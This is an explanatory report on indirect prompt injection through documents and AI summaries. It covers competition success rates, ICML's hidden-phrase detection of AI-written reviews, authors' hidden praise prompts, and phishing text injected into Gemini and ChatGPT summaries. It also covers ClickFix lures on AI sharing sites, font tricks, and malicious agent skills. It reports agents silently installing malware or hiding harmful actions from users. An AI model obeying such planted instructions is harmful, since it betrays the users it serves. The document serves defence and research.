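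When an attack failed, Claude more often refused openly, while the other models tended to ignore the instruction without comment. A courier can tell from an open refusal that something is wrong with the document, but one who gets an ordinary summary may send the file on to a colleague whose assistant is less resistant.

A stored note is also unlikely to be removed by accident. Varonis points out that the CoSnitch note would have remained after the user changed their password, logged in again or even re-enrolled the device, which are normal steps after a break-in. The user would have had to find the note in Copilot's settings and delete it.

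### How often current models obey

The largest body of public evidence comes from a three-week competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026). Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with several AI developers and with government institutes from Britain and the United States. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, without knowing which model they were attacking.

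In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary task, and the participant could write part of the material the agent would read. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker tries to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

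By this standard, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3.2%. Participants succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable, with a success rate of 8.5%, followed by Kimi K2 at 4.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) had the lowest rates. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 also did comparatively well. The other models were Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 VL, Meta's SecAlign 70B and two of Amazon's Nova models.

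The models took the harmful action more often than these figures show. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the test on the final reply. An attentive user might have noticed something wrong in some of the others.

A low success rate per attempt can also understate what a persistent attacker can achieve. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 199 of every 200 attempts, yet participants eventually broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

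Real attempts are not independent, as February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 show. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt to attack the model as it operated a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 90% after 12 tries. The measured figure was 78.6% after 200, probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. With safeguards, it was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so the model's vulnerability can depend heavily on the setting.

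Many published attack success rates come from running a fixed list of attack texts against every model. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated way to test agents, argues that a fixed list measures resistance only to the attacks on it. A determined attacker sees what fails and rewrites it. Developers can also train their models on well-known attack texts, which lowers the measured rate but may not protect against new wording. Tests that adapt to the model have repeatedly contradicted reassuring results from fixed lists.

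Attackers can now automate this rewriting. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), language models wrote the attacks and revised them after each failure. The defending models held up less well against more capable attacking models. An attack from an existing testing toolkit succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios, while the study's adaptive method succeeded in 6, using at most 25 queries to the defending model. Both numbers are small, but the study tested its strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, separately. The study concluded that prompt injection "is not solved".

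Newer models from at least some developers resist hidden instructions better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the rate at which attacks succeed within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark.

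If 129 independent trials all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (3 divided by 129, a standard approximation for a 95% upper limit). After a public challenge in which some 6,000 attempts failed, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that training seemed to have made these attacks much harder. He still advised against using a model where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. For that challenge, the same approximation gives an upper limit of about 1 in 2,000, but this applies only to attacks like the ones people tried.

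Progress is also uneven. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, on average across its models. GPT-5 failed in 26.3% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 12.6%, but the small GPT-5 Nano failed in 8.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so its low rate is not evidence of robustness. The large gap between these rates and Opus 5's reflects differences in the tests as well as the models.

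These percentages don't measure the chance that a particular courier's upload will cause harm. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Someone who plants text in a CV doesn't know what the recruiter will ask, and usually doesn't know which assistant will read the file. Most models in the competition also ran with reasoning mode off, which may have made them easier to fool, since Kimi K2 resisted better with it on.

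But an attacker can test attacks on their own account first and send out only a version that works. It may not matter much which assistant the courier uses. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, but attacks that had worked only on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

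The rates also depend on how the text arrives. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) found that a model's resistance to attacks through one channel does not predict its resistance through another. The competition placed its attacks in material that agents read while working, such as emails, web pages and code. It did not test prompts that people paste or that a link fills in for them, and models may well obey those more often.

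## What happened when conferences hid instructions in papers sent to reviewers?

In early 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid an instruction to AI models in the papers it sent out for peer review. Of the reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, 506 submitted reviews showing that a model had followed the instruction. This is the clearest field evidence of people carrying a hidden instruction to an AI system and bringing back the result. The reviewers gave the papers to AI systems, which returned text with a mark in it, and the reviewers submitted that text to the conference. Some authors had already hidden instructions in their own papers to ask AI models for favourable reviews.

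### Authors who asked for praise

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that research papers from 14 academic institutions in eight countries contained hidden prompts. According to its description, quoted in Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* (2025), the prompts were one to three sentences long, in white or extremely small letters, and told AI readers to give only a positive review or to leave out any negatives. One asked for a recommendation based on the paper's "exceptional novelty". Ten days later, Nature reported 18 such papers, all related to computer science, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Their authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries.

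These instructions could work only if a reviewer gave the paper to an AI system. One author used this as a defence, calling the hidden text a test of whether reviewers were following the rules. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* rejects that defence because the prompts consistently served the authors' interests. They were also badly designed for a test, because a favourable review doesn't reveal that an AI wrote it, whereas an unusual phrase might.

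The organisers of ICLR, another large machine learning conference, now class hidden instructions to AI models as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026). The practice has continued and has reached journals. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that a publisher retracted a biomedical engineering paper that contained a hidden prompt. It also describes a preprint (a paper posted online before publication) with an instruction inside a figure, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. The instruction was to give a "balanced but ultimately good review", which would look less suspicious than pure praise. Nick Brown, who investigates problems in research papers, found the instruction by searching the file for the word "Ignore".

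### Whether hidden requests sway AI reviews

In December 2025, Gharami and colleagues tested hidden instructions in 20 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half of which the conference had rejected. In the visible request, they told ChatGPT 5.1, Grok and Gemini Pro to review the papers as strictly as possible. Most reviews still recommended "Weak Accept", and very few recommended any kind of rejection.

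The study doesn't report how the same models scored the papers without the hidden text, so it can't show how much the text changed the scores. The models might have rated the papers highly anyway. A larger test by Keuper, which Gharami and colleagues summarise, used 1,000 papers and compared clean and altered versions. Many models leaned towards acceptance even without an attack, but simple white text raised the ratings strongly, sometimes to perfect acceptance scores. This test is better evidence that hidden requests can work, at least on the models of 2025.

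Authors may not need hidden text to manipulate an AI review. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) reworded papers' abstracts without changing the science. The strongest version succeeded about 38% of the time. It raised acceptance ratings by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini, and it took about five minutes and cost about one dollar per paper. The reworded abstracts contain no instructions, so this isn't prompt injection. But a reviewer who uploads the paper still passes the manipulation to the AI, and a search for hidden text would not find it.

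### How ICML marked its papers

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the two AI policies at ICML 2026, which received 24,661 papers. The conservative policy banned language models at every stage of reviewing. The permissive policy let reviewers use one to understand the paper or polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Reviewers who had insisted on the permissive policy did not have to follow the conservative one.

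The organisers describe their method in Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*:

1. They made a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random.
3. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF that told a language model to include both phrases in the review. A person reading the PDF would not see it.
4. They searched each submitted review for the two phrases that belonged to its paper.
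5. A person checked every match, because a reviewer might have noticed the instruction and mentioned it in the review.

The random draw protects reviewers who write their own reviews. The method is based on *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which points out that a detector based on writing style can wrongly accuse the same person repeatedly if that person writes like an AI. A random draw doesn't depend on how anyone writes, so the chance of a false match has a known limit.

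With 170,000 phrases, the number of possible pairs is:

170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion

A review that happened to contain exactly two of the phrases would therefore have a 1 in 14.4 billion chance of matching its paper's pair. A longer review might contain more of them. If it contains k phrases, it contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and its chance of a false match is:

k(k − 1)/2 ÷ 14.4 billion

A review with eight of the phrases contains 28 pairs, so its chance of a false match is about 1 in 500 million. Reviewers wrote roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. If each contained eight of the phrases, the chance of any false match would be at most 53,000 × 28 ÷ 14.4 billion, or about 1 in 10,000. The organisers calculated the same figure. The manual check was an additional safeguard against false matches.

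### What the search found

The search flagged 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI. That is about 1% of all reviews at the conference and 1.5% of those written under that agreement. The 506 people who wrote them made up about 4.5% of the reviewers who had agreed to this.

The organisers deleted the flagged reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 of the 506 flagged reviewers were authors who had to review in return for submitting their own work. The search flagged more than half of the reviews by 51 of the 506, and ICML removed those 51 from the reviewer pool.

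The reviewers knew they were using AI after agreeing not to, but they didn't know they were carrying a hidden instruction into the model and its mark back out in their reviews. This makes them couriers, even though the instruction came from the conference and did no harm in itself. They could have found out, because the method was public for almost the entire review period, but the warnings evidently didn't reach everyone or didn't change what they did.

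### Why the count is a floor

The search could flag a review only if three things happened. The reviewer had to give the marked PDF to a model, the model had to follow the instruction, and both phrases had to remain in the submitted review. The flagged share F is the product of the three rates:

F = U × O × S

The search found both phrases in 1.5% of reviews. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time. If the models that reviewers used followed it 80% of the time, the 1.5% could mean that reviewers uploaded the PDF for 3% of reviews and kept both phrases 63% of the time, or that they uploaded it for 10% and kept them 19% of the time. The results therefore don't show how likely a reviewer who used AI was to pass on the phrases.

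Other evidence suggests that the search missed most AI use. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of the 732 respondents who had worked under the ban said they had used a language model anyway. The survey excluded people the conference had already caught, but it counted any use, including polishing a finished review, which doesn't require uploading the paper. A commercial text detector classified only 52.2% of reviews of papers under the ban as human-written. This evidence is weaker because such detectors often mistake AI-polished writing for AI-generated writing.

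The same search flagged about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews written under the permissive policy, though ICML took no action on those. This is about twice the rate under the ban, while the share of survey respondents who reported using AI was four times as high (91.5%). The two increases probably differ because the mark tracks copying more closely than AI use. Agarwal and colleagues say it may catch only the most careless cases, in which a reviewer uploads the PDF and pastes the answer straight into the review.

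Having a second model reword the answer might not have removed the mark. When Rao and colleagues tried this on older models, over 94% of marked reviews kept the mark. Their marks included invented citations and unusual technical terms in quotation marks, which a model tends to leave unchanged when it paraphrases. ICML's phrases may have been more likely to disappear in rewording. Reviewers who read the answer and then wrote the review in their own words would mostly have escaped detection.

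The 80% obedience rate is far above the success rates in Gray Swan's competition, probably because the attacks there called for harmful actions, while ICML asked only for two harmless phrases in a review the model was already writing. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would obey an instruction to steal data. It is more relevant to instructions for small changes that fit the user's task, such as assessing a paper more kindly.

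### The dispute over hidden marks

NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, used hidden prompts later in 2026. It bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots, because this breaches confidentiality, but lets them use chatbots for background research. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports objections from reviewers who found the prompts.

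Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the relationship peer review depends on. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which made some of the hidden prompts visible. When he first saw one in a paper, he assumed its authors had planted it and initially rejected the paper. He reversed his decision only after he found hidden prompts in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing them on Reddit. Auer fears that other reviewers have rejected papers for the same reason.

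His mistake was understandable, because an author's request for praise and a conference's test can both appear as white text in a paper's file, and nothing in the file shows who added them. ICML treats the two differently and accepts prompts that are "intended to detect if LLMs are being used by reviewers", according to Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025). A reviewer who finds the text can tell them apart only by reading what it asks for, and must also know that conferences plant such text. The NeurIPS committee says it has told reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise the papers, but it can't tell those who never mention what they found.

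Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own paper. She called the method a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved and puts too much blame on reviewers. ICML's low false-positive rate depends on drawing rare phrases at random for each paper, so the guarantee that Rao and colleagues proved would not apply if every paper carried the same phrases. One of the NeurIPS phrases was "This work addresses the central challenge", which a person could easily write. The committee has declined to discuss the details, saying this would make the method less effective.

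Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the ICML effort and shared its method with NeurIPS, replied that hidden prompts are "viable and feasible". He pointed to the hundreds of reviewers ICML had caught. He also said researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of colleagues who pasted in AI-generated reviews without any effort.

Auer also thinks banning AI is the wrong approach, and one result from ICML gives him some support. The conference randomly moved some papers from the permissive policy to the ban, and Kim and colleagues found that it accepted similar shares of both groups, 27.0% of the papers it moved and 26.5% of those it left under the permissive policy. However, many reviewers ignored their policy, so this does not show that AI use itself has no effect, nor does it address the concern about confidentiality.

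Several people in the ICML survey praised the hidden marks but called them "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could get round them. The method works only while models follow instructions their users can't see. If models stop, conferences will lose this way of catching reviewers, but authors' hidden requests for praise will stop working too.

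## How does an AI's answer lead a person to carry out an attacker's instructions?

An AI's answer can lead a person to carry out an attacker's instructions in four main ways. The attacker can manipulate an AI so that its answer, such as a summary, contains the instructions, or publish them on an AI company's website so that they look like the AI's advice. An assistant can call a harmful page safe because it can't read everything on the page, and an agent can ask its user to complete a setup step that an attacker planted. Criminals have used fake AI advice and planted setup steps in real attacks, including a September 2026 campaign with at least 40 infections. The evidence for manipulated summaries and wrongly approved pages comes from laboratory demonstrations, with no known victims.

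Nearly all of this evidence comes from security firms that sell protection against such attacks, which gives them a reason to make the threat look large. They document the technical steps well, but some of their claims go beyond their data.

### How ClickFix works and why it needs a person

In a ClickFix attack, the attacker shows a person a false problem and gets them to paste in a harmful command as the fix. Many ClickFix pages imitate a CAPTCHA, the test that websites use to tell people from programs. To pass the fake test, visitors must open a window that accepts typed commands, such as Terminal on a Mac or the Run box on Windows, paste in a line of text, and press Enter. The text is a command that downloads and runs a harmful program. Attackers often encode part of the command, so it looks like random letters even to someone who reads it first.

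Microsoft (2025) reported that ClickFix had become more popular over the previous year, with campaigns aimed at thousands of devices. A web page can't normally start a program on a visitor's computer, so the attacker needs the visitor to do it. Having the visitor run the command also avoids some security checks. Gatekeeper, a macOS safeguard, checks downloaded apps, but according to Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, it doesn't inspect commands pasted into Terminal. Microsoft warns that ClickFix can get past automated security products because a person launches the command.

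Some attackers try to show the lure only to people. Microsoft (2026) followed a campaign against Mac users that at first showed its ClickFix pages openly. Later, the attackers' server checked each visitor's browser and showed the lure mainly to browsers that looked like they were running on real Macs, so automated scanners were less likely to find it.

Attackers may also need a password that only the person knows. SC Media's *New macOS stealer uses social engineering and coercion* (2026) describes malware that shows a fake password prompt after the victim pastes the command. If the victim cancels, the malware keeps closing essential programs, including browsers, for up to 83 hours. The security firm Group-IB counted at least 100 victims in 33 countries over about two months.

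An attacker who controls an AI's answer often still needs the user to act. A chatbot in a browser tab can write a command but can't run it on the user's computer. It doesn't have the user's login password and usually can't make a payment. An agent may be able to run the command, but it may still need the user to enter a password or grant a permission.

### Summaries that contain the attacker's message

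*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an attack on Google's Gemini assistant that a researcher submitted to 0DIN, a programme that rewards people for finding flaws in generative AI. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email with an instruction hidden in white, zero-size text. Tags around the instruction mark it as coming from an administrator. The email needs no links or attachments, so a spam filter finds only text that looks harmless.

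The recipient opens the email and asks Gemini to summarise it. Gemini writes the summary and adds a warning that the recipient's Gmail password is no longer safe, with a phone number to call. In a real attack, whoever answered the phone would pose as technical support and ask for a password or money. The recipient carries the attack to Gemini by giving it the email, and from Gemini by calling the number.

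This was a demonstration, and a Google spokesperson told IT Brew that he had not yet seen attackers use such tactics. His statement, in IT Brew's *In summary*, described continuing work on Google's defences but no specific fix. Five days after 0DIN published the attack, Kev Breen of the security firm Immersive showed that it still worked, though Gemini's answer in his test began with a mention of a hidden warning in the email's signature. That could make a careful reader suspicious, but someone else might take a "hidden warning" as one more reason to worry.

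The security firm CloudSEK tested whether an AI summary could deliver ClickFix instructions. It built a web page with a few harmless paragraphs about nerve signals and the immune system. It then hid dozens of copies of the ClickFix steps in the page, along with an instruction to output those steps and ignore everything else. The repetition, which CloudSEK calls "prompt overdose", is meant to make the attacker's text most of what the model reads.

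When the summarising tool Sider.ai processed the page, its summary included instructions to open the Windows Run box, paste a command and press Enter. CloudSEK used a harmless command for the test. Most summaries contained only these ClickFix steps, while some also mentioned the visible text. A summariser that CloudSEK built gave the same result.

CloudSEK concludes too broadly that any summariser that takes in unfiltered web pages is vulnerable. It reports results for only one named commercial product and its own tool, and doesn't say how many attempts it made. It also reports no comparison with a page that contained the instructions only once, so the test can't show whether repeating them helped. There were no victims, and CloudSEK reports no fix by Sider.ai.

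The most recent demonstration is *ChatGPhish*, published in May 2026 by Permiso, another security firm. Permiso added an instruction to the description page of a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and worded it as a formatting requirement for summaries. A user then opened the page in Firefox and chose to summarise it with ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote a real summary of the project, followed by a false alert about a new device on the user's account and a link to click.

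ChatGPT's website displayed the link as part of the answer, without showing that it came from the GitHub page. Permiso also tried a picture of a QR code. If the user scanned it with a phone, the phone would open a site whose address had never appeared on the computer screen, so the computer's protections against bad links couldn't check it. Even if the user didn't scan the code, ChatGPT's website loaded the picture automatically, which sent the user's internet address and the time of the answer to whoever hosted the picture.

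The attack also worked on an ordinary web page that Permiso had made, so the problem wasn't specific to GitHub. Permiso says the browser version is more dangerous than the email version, because the user doesn't have to receive anything and the attack doesn't pass through mail filters. But an attacker can email a chosen person, while a web page works only if someone visits it and asks for a summary.

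Permiso shows successful examples but gives no success rate and reports no real victims. It first reported the attack to OpenAI on 29 April and was told that it couldn't be reproduced. OpenAI's reporting programme classed a revised version as "not applicable" and then as a duplicate of an earlier report, which suggests that someone else had already found the problem. Permiso's timeline ends on 29 May and lists no fix. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) notes that the attack doesn't compromise ChatGPT itself.

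Gemini and ChatGPT both did what the user asked and then added the attacker's message. This gives the user less reason for suspicion than the answer in CloudSEK's test, which turned an article about nerve signals into computer instructions. None of the three tests involved ordinary users, so they can't show how many people would act on such a summary. That depends on how much people generally trust and check summaries.

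### Harmful advice under an AI's name

ChatGPT, Grok and Claude let users publish a conversation at a public address on the company's own website. Criminals have used this to publish harmful instructions, which doesn't require manipulating the assistant that a person is using.

Huntress, a security firm, investigated one such case on 5 December 2025. A Mac user had searched Google for how to clear disk space. Two shared conversations, one with ChatGPT and one with Grok, appeared near the top of the results. The user opened the ChatGPT conversation and found neat, numbered steps with assurances that they wouldn't affect personal data. One step was to paste a command into Terminal.

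The command started a script that asked for the "System Password". The request didn't look like a real macOS password window, but the user entered the password anyway. The script checked it in the background, used it to take full control of the Mac, and installed Atomic macOS Stealer (AMOS), which sends the attacker saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. AMOS also looks for two cryptocurrency apps and replaces them with fakes that ask the owner to re-enter their recovery phrase, so the attacker may need the victim's help a third time.

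Huntress confirmed only this one victim, but it found the same kind of results for several similar searches, so the attackers had probably prepared for many more. Its report mentions no response from OpenAI or xAI, the company behind Grok.

Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) explains how attackers prepare such a conversation. They get the chatbot to write an installation or cleaning guide that contains their command. Then they remove the earlier messages that would reveal how they did it and share only the helpful-looking part. Finally, they pay for an advert or use tricks to raise the page in search results. The chatbot did write the guide, but at the request of the attacker rather than the person who later reads it.

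Security firms disagree about whether this counts as ClickFix. Huntress wrote that its case was not ClickFix, because it involved no false test or familiar lure. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* calls a similar campaign a variation of ClickFix. In that campaign, a shared ChatGPT conversation posed as an installation guide for OpenAI's Atlas browser. The pasted command does the same thing as in a ClickFix attack, but the Mac user already had a real problem and was looking for instructions, whereas ClickFix attackers have to invent a problem.

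In the Atlas campaign, a line above the conversation could have alerted readers, because it identified the page as a copy of a chat between ChatGPT and an anonymous user. Kaspersky also found that when someone asked ChatGPT whether to follow the instructions, it answered that this wasn't safe. Readers who found the guide convincing because of ChatGPT's name could therefore have received a warning by asking ChatGPT about it.

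Attackers kept using AI companies' websites in 2026. Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* follows one group of adverts from April to June. At first the adverts led to copies of AI tools' download pages, hosted on a free service. From 6 May, they increasingly led to shared conversations on Claude's own site. The attackers made these look like a guide from Apple Support, with instructions to paste a command into Terminal. The command installed another program that steals passwords.

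Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* reports a July campaign that used a Claude Artifact, a small web page that users can make with Claude and publish on Claude's site. The page looked like the download page for Claude's desktop app, although it was labeled "user-generated and unverified". People who searched Bing for the app found the page and downloaded malware from it, without having to paste a command.

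*Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* (Palmer, 2026) describes a customised version of ChatGPT that attackers made in September and called "Plus 5.6". People who searched Google for ChatGPT reached it through an advert. The chatbot told them that availability was limited and gave them a link to a "backup domain". A fake CAPTCHA on that site got them to paste a command, which installed a program that let the attackers control the computer and record through its camera and microphone.

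The four investigations counted different things:

| When | Lure | Known scale | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Shared ChatGPT and Grok conversations | 1 confirmed victim (Huntress) | No fix in the report |
| April to June 2026 | Fake download pages, then shared Claude conversations | About 2,530 visits, 626 of them to Claude conversations (Trend Micro) | Anthropic banned the accounts and disabled the conversations |
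| July 2026 | Page on Claude's site | More than 29 organisations (Huntress) | Page gone by 22 July |
| September 2026 | Customised ChatGPT | At least 40 infections (Palmer) | "Plus 5.6" gone by 25 September |

Trend Micro's summary reports "over 2,000 victims", but its weekly figures are "traffic hits". A hit shows that someone reached a page, not that they ran the command, and one person can cause several hits. None of these reports gives the share of visitors who followed the instructions, so we can't compare the lures' success rates with the click rates from phishing tests.

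Removing a page has only a limited effect. Huntress says such lures may stay up for only hours or days but can reach many people in that time. After the July page was gone, Huntress kept seeing incidents through August from the outside site it had sent people to. Researchers also found another customised ChatGPT from the September campaign after the first was gone. Anthropic told Trend Micro that it was adding further protections to its sharing feature.

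A government alert from Azerbaijan, *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected*, describes the same kind of attack that security firms have reported. It involved a shared page on ChatGPT's site with a false outage notice and instructions to download a desktop app, which was malware.

Two security firms differ on why people follow such instructions. Trend Micro thinks the attackers wanted technically skilled people, who paste commands so often that one more wouldn't seem unusual. Push Security, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse Shared Content for ChatGPT Phishing Campaign*, blames AI tools for making command-line installation normal for people who can't tell a good command from a bad one. Both could be right, but neither firm reports how experienced the victims were.

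Attackers also use AI brands in ordinary phishing that involves no AI system. Microsoft (2026) describes emails sent under the name ChatGPT that gave recipients seven days to update their payment method.

### Pages that an assistant wrongly calls safe

Asking an assistant about suspicious instructions helps only if the assistant can read what the person sees. LayerX, a browser security firm, built a page where the assistant couldn't.

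The trick uses a font, a file that determines which shape the browser draws for each character. A font can assign any shape to any character. If it draws "q" as "o" and "x" as "k", a person viewing a page whose file contains "qx" will see "ok", while an assistant that reads only the file will receive "qx".

LayerX's page contained two texts. The first was harmless fan fiction about a video game, in letters one pixel high and the same colour as the background. The second was a meaningless string of characters in the file, but the font displayed it as large green text on the screen. This text told visitors they could find an "easter egg", a hidden extra for fans of the game, by typing commands into their terminal. The commands would have given an attacker control of their computer.

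In LayerX's scenario, a wary visitor asks an assistant whether the instructions are safe. The assistant fetches the file, finds fan fiction and apparent noise, and answers that the page is safe. In December 2025, LayerX tried this with 11 assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. None detected the danger, even when LayerX worded its questions to help them find it, and many encouraged the visitor to follow the steps.

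The assistant's mistake was to say the page was safe when it had read only the file. The page gave it no instructions, so this isn't prompt injection, and training a model to resist injected instructions wouldn't correct the mistake. LayerX recommends that assistants compare the file with the page as it appears on the screen, or at least not call a page safe when they can't make that comparison.

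All 11 assistants in LayerX's test read the page's text without displaying it, so the test doesn't support LayerX's claim that a font can compromise "every AI system in the market". An assistant that worked from a picture of the page would see the same green text as the visitor. The test was also a laboratory demonstration, and LayerX reports no victims.

LayerX says that only Microsoft fully addressed the problem. Google first gave it a high priority but closed the case in January 2026 because the attack relied too much on social engineering. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and The Browser Company, which makes the AI browser Dia, said the problem was outside the scope of their reporting programmes. Perplexity compared it to someone reading bad advice on a website and choosing to follow it.

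Perplexity is right that the assistant didn't run anything and that the person made the final decision. But the comparison leaves out that the person doubted the advice and asked the assistant to check it. Someone without an assistant might have closed the page.

Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) advises people to paste the exact command into the assistant instead of asking about the page. With this trick, copying the green text would produce the meaningless characters from the file, which would be a warning. Typing the command into the chat would give the assistant the text the person saw.

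The trick can also work in the other direction. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (2025) studied fonts that hide instructions from people but not from the model. A person could unknowingly pass those instructions to an assistant, just as they could with white text on a white background.

### Setup steps that an agent passes to its user

OpenClaw is an AI agent that can run programs and use files on its owner's computer. Users can add "skills", packages of written instructions for particular tasks, from a marketplace called ClawHub. In February 2026, Trend Micro reported 39 skills there that led to a new version of AMOS, the program the Mac user had installed in December.

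The attack began when a user added one of these skills. Its instructions included a notice that the skill needed another tool to work. The agent visited the website given in the notice and found a command to install the supposed tool. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the trick and stopped, but one running on GPT-4o either installed the program without telling the user or kept asking the user to install it.

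Trend Micro doesn't say how many times it tried each model, and newer models have replaced both. The comparison shows that the choice of model can matter, but not what a current agent would do. A more capable model isn't necessarily safer. Trend Micro notes that if a model can run the command itself and doesn't suspect anything, it could complete the installation without the user pasting the command.

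The attackers still needed the user to act after that. macOS's security check had rejected the program, so the user had to go past a warning to run it. A user who believed the agent's claim that the tool was necessary had a reason to do so. The program then opened a fake window that asked for the Mac's password, and requested permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager. OpenClaw users might already have given that permission. Finally, the program collected documents, notes and saved passwords and sent them to the attackers.

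This was a real attack, since the skills were on a public marketplace. Trend Micro counted 39 skills but doesn't report the number of victims. ClawHub had removed all of the skills by the time of the report, although their code was still available in its GitHub repository.

ClawHub then started scanning skills for malware. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked. Two posed as assistants for financial traders and used the same kind of false setup requirement, with a page of instructions for pasting a command into Terminal. The marketplace's automatic check had passed one and given no verdict on the other. A third skill contained 22 megabytes of filler, which made its file too large for many scanners to examine. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts behind them.

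One of the five offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges, and needed neither a command nor a password. It made the agent download a list of about 60 financial products before answering any question. Each product had a link that could earn the skill's publisher a commission, and the skill instructed the agent always to use those links. The user would see what looked like expert advice and could complete the scheme by opening an account. The publisher could change the list, and with it the agent's recommendations, at any time without the user installing anything new.

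## Do people check AI summaries before acting on them or passing them on?

People seldom open the sources behind an AI summary. Browsing data from 900 American adults shows that they clicked a cited source about 1% of the times Google showed them an AI summary. In surveys and interviews, however, people often say they check. In experiments, the wording of a summary changed what people said they would buy, even though they rated other information as more helpful. There is less evidence about people forwarding summaries.

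Trust, checking and acting are different things, although studies often mix them. Someone can distrust an answer, not check it, and still act on it. Trust is how accurate or believable people say an answer is when asked. Checking means comparing the answer with its sources, which researchers usually measure by counting clicks. Acting means buying something, following advice or sharing the answer.

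Only one of the studies below, a study of fake reviews, involved an attacker. The others show how people treat ordinary summaries, and people would probably treat a manipulated summary the same way if it looked ordinary.

### What people say they trust

The largest experiment on this is *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), which involved 4,927 people representative of the adult US population. It used nine search questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, with answers taken from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google shows with its search results. Some participants saw the answers presented as AI output, and others saw the same information presented as ordinary search results. Participants rated the information on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and said how willing they would be to share it with a friend.

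On average, people trusted the information less and were less willing to share it when they believed it came from AI. The sharing result is firmer, because only the trust result's significance level changed when Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the groups to see how often chance would produce such differences.

Other participants saw the AI version with references added, and they trusted it more and were more willing to share it. Broken or invented references raised trust just as much as valid ones. References also led people to click more and spend longer on the answer, but this evidently didn't help them tell good references from bad. An attacker who controls part of an answer could therefore make it more convincing by adding a few references.

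Showing uncertainty had the opposite effect. One version highlighted text in orange where the AI's confidence was low, and another also highlighted text in green where it was high. Both versions lowered trust and willingness to share compared with no highlighting, but the orange-only version did so more. This gives companies a commercial reason not to show uncertainty.

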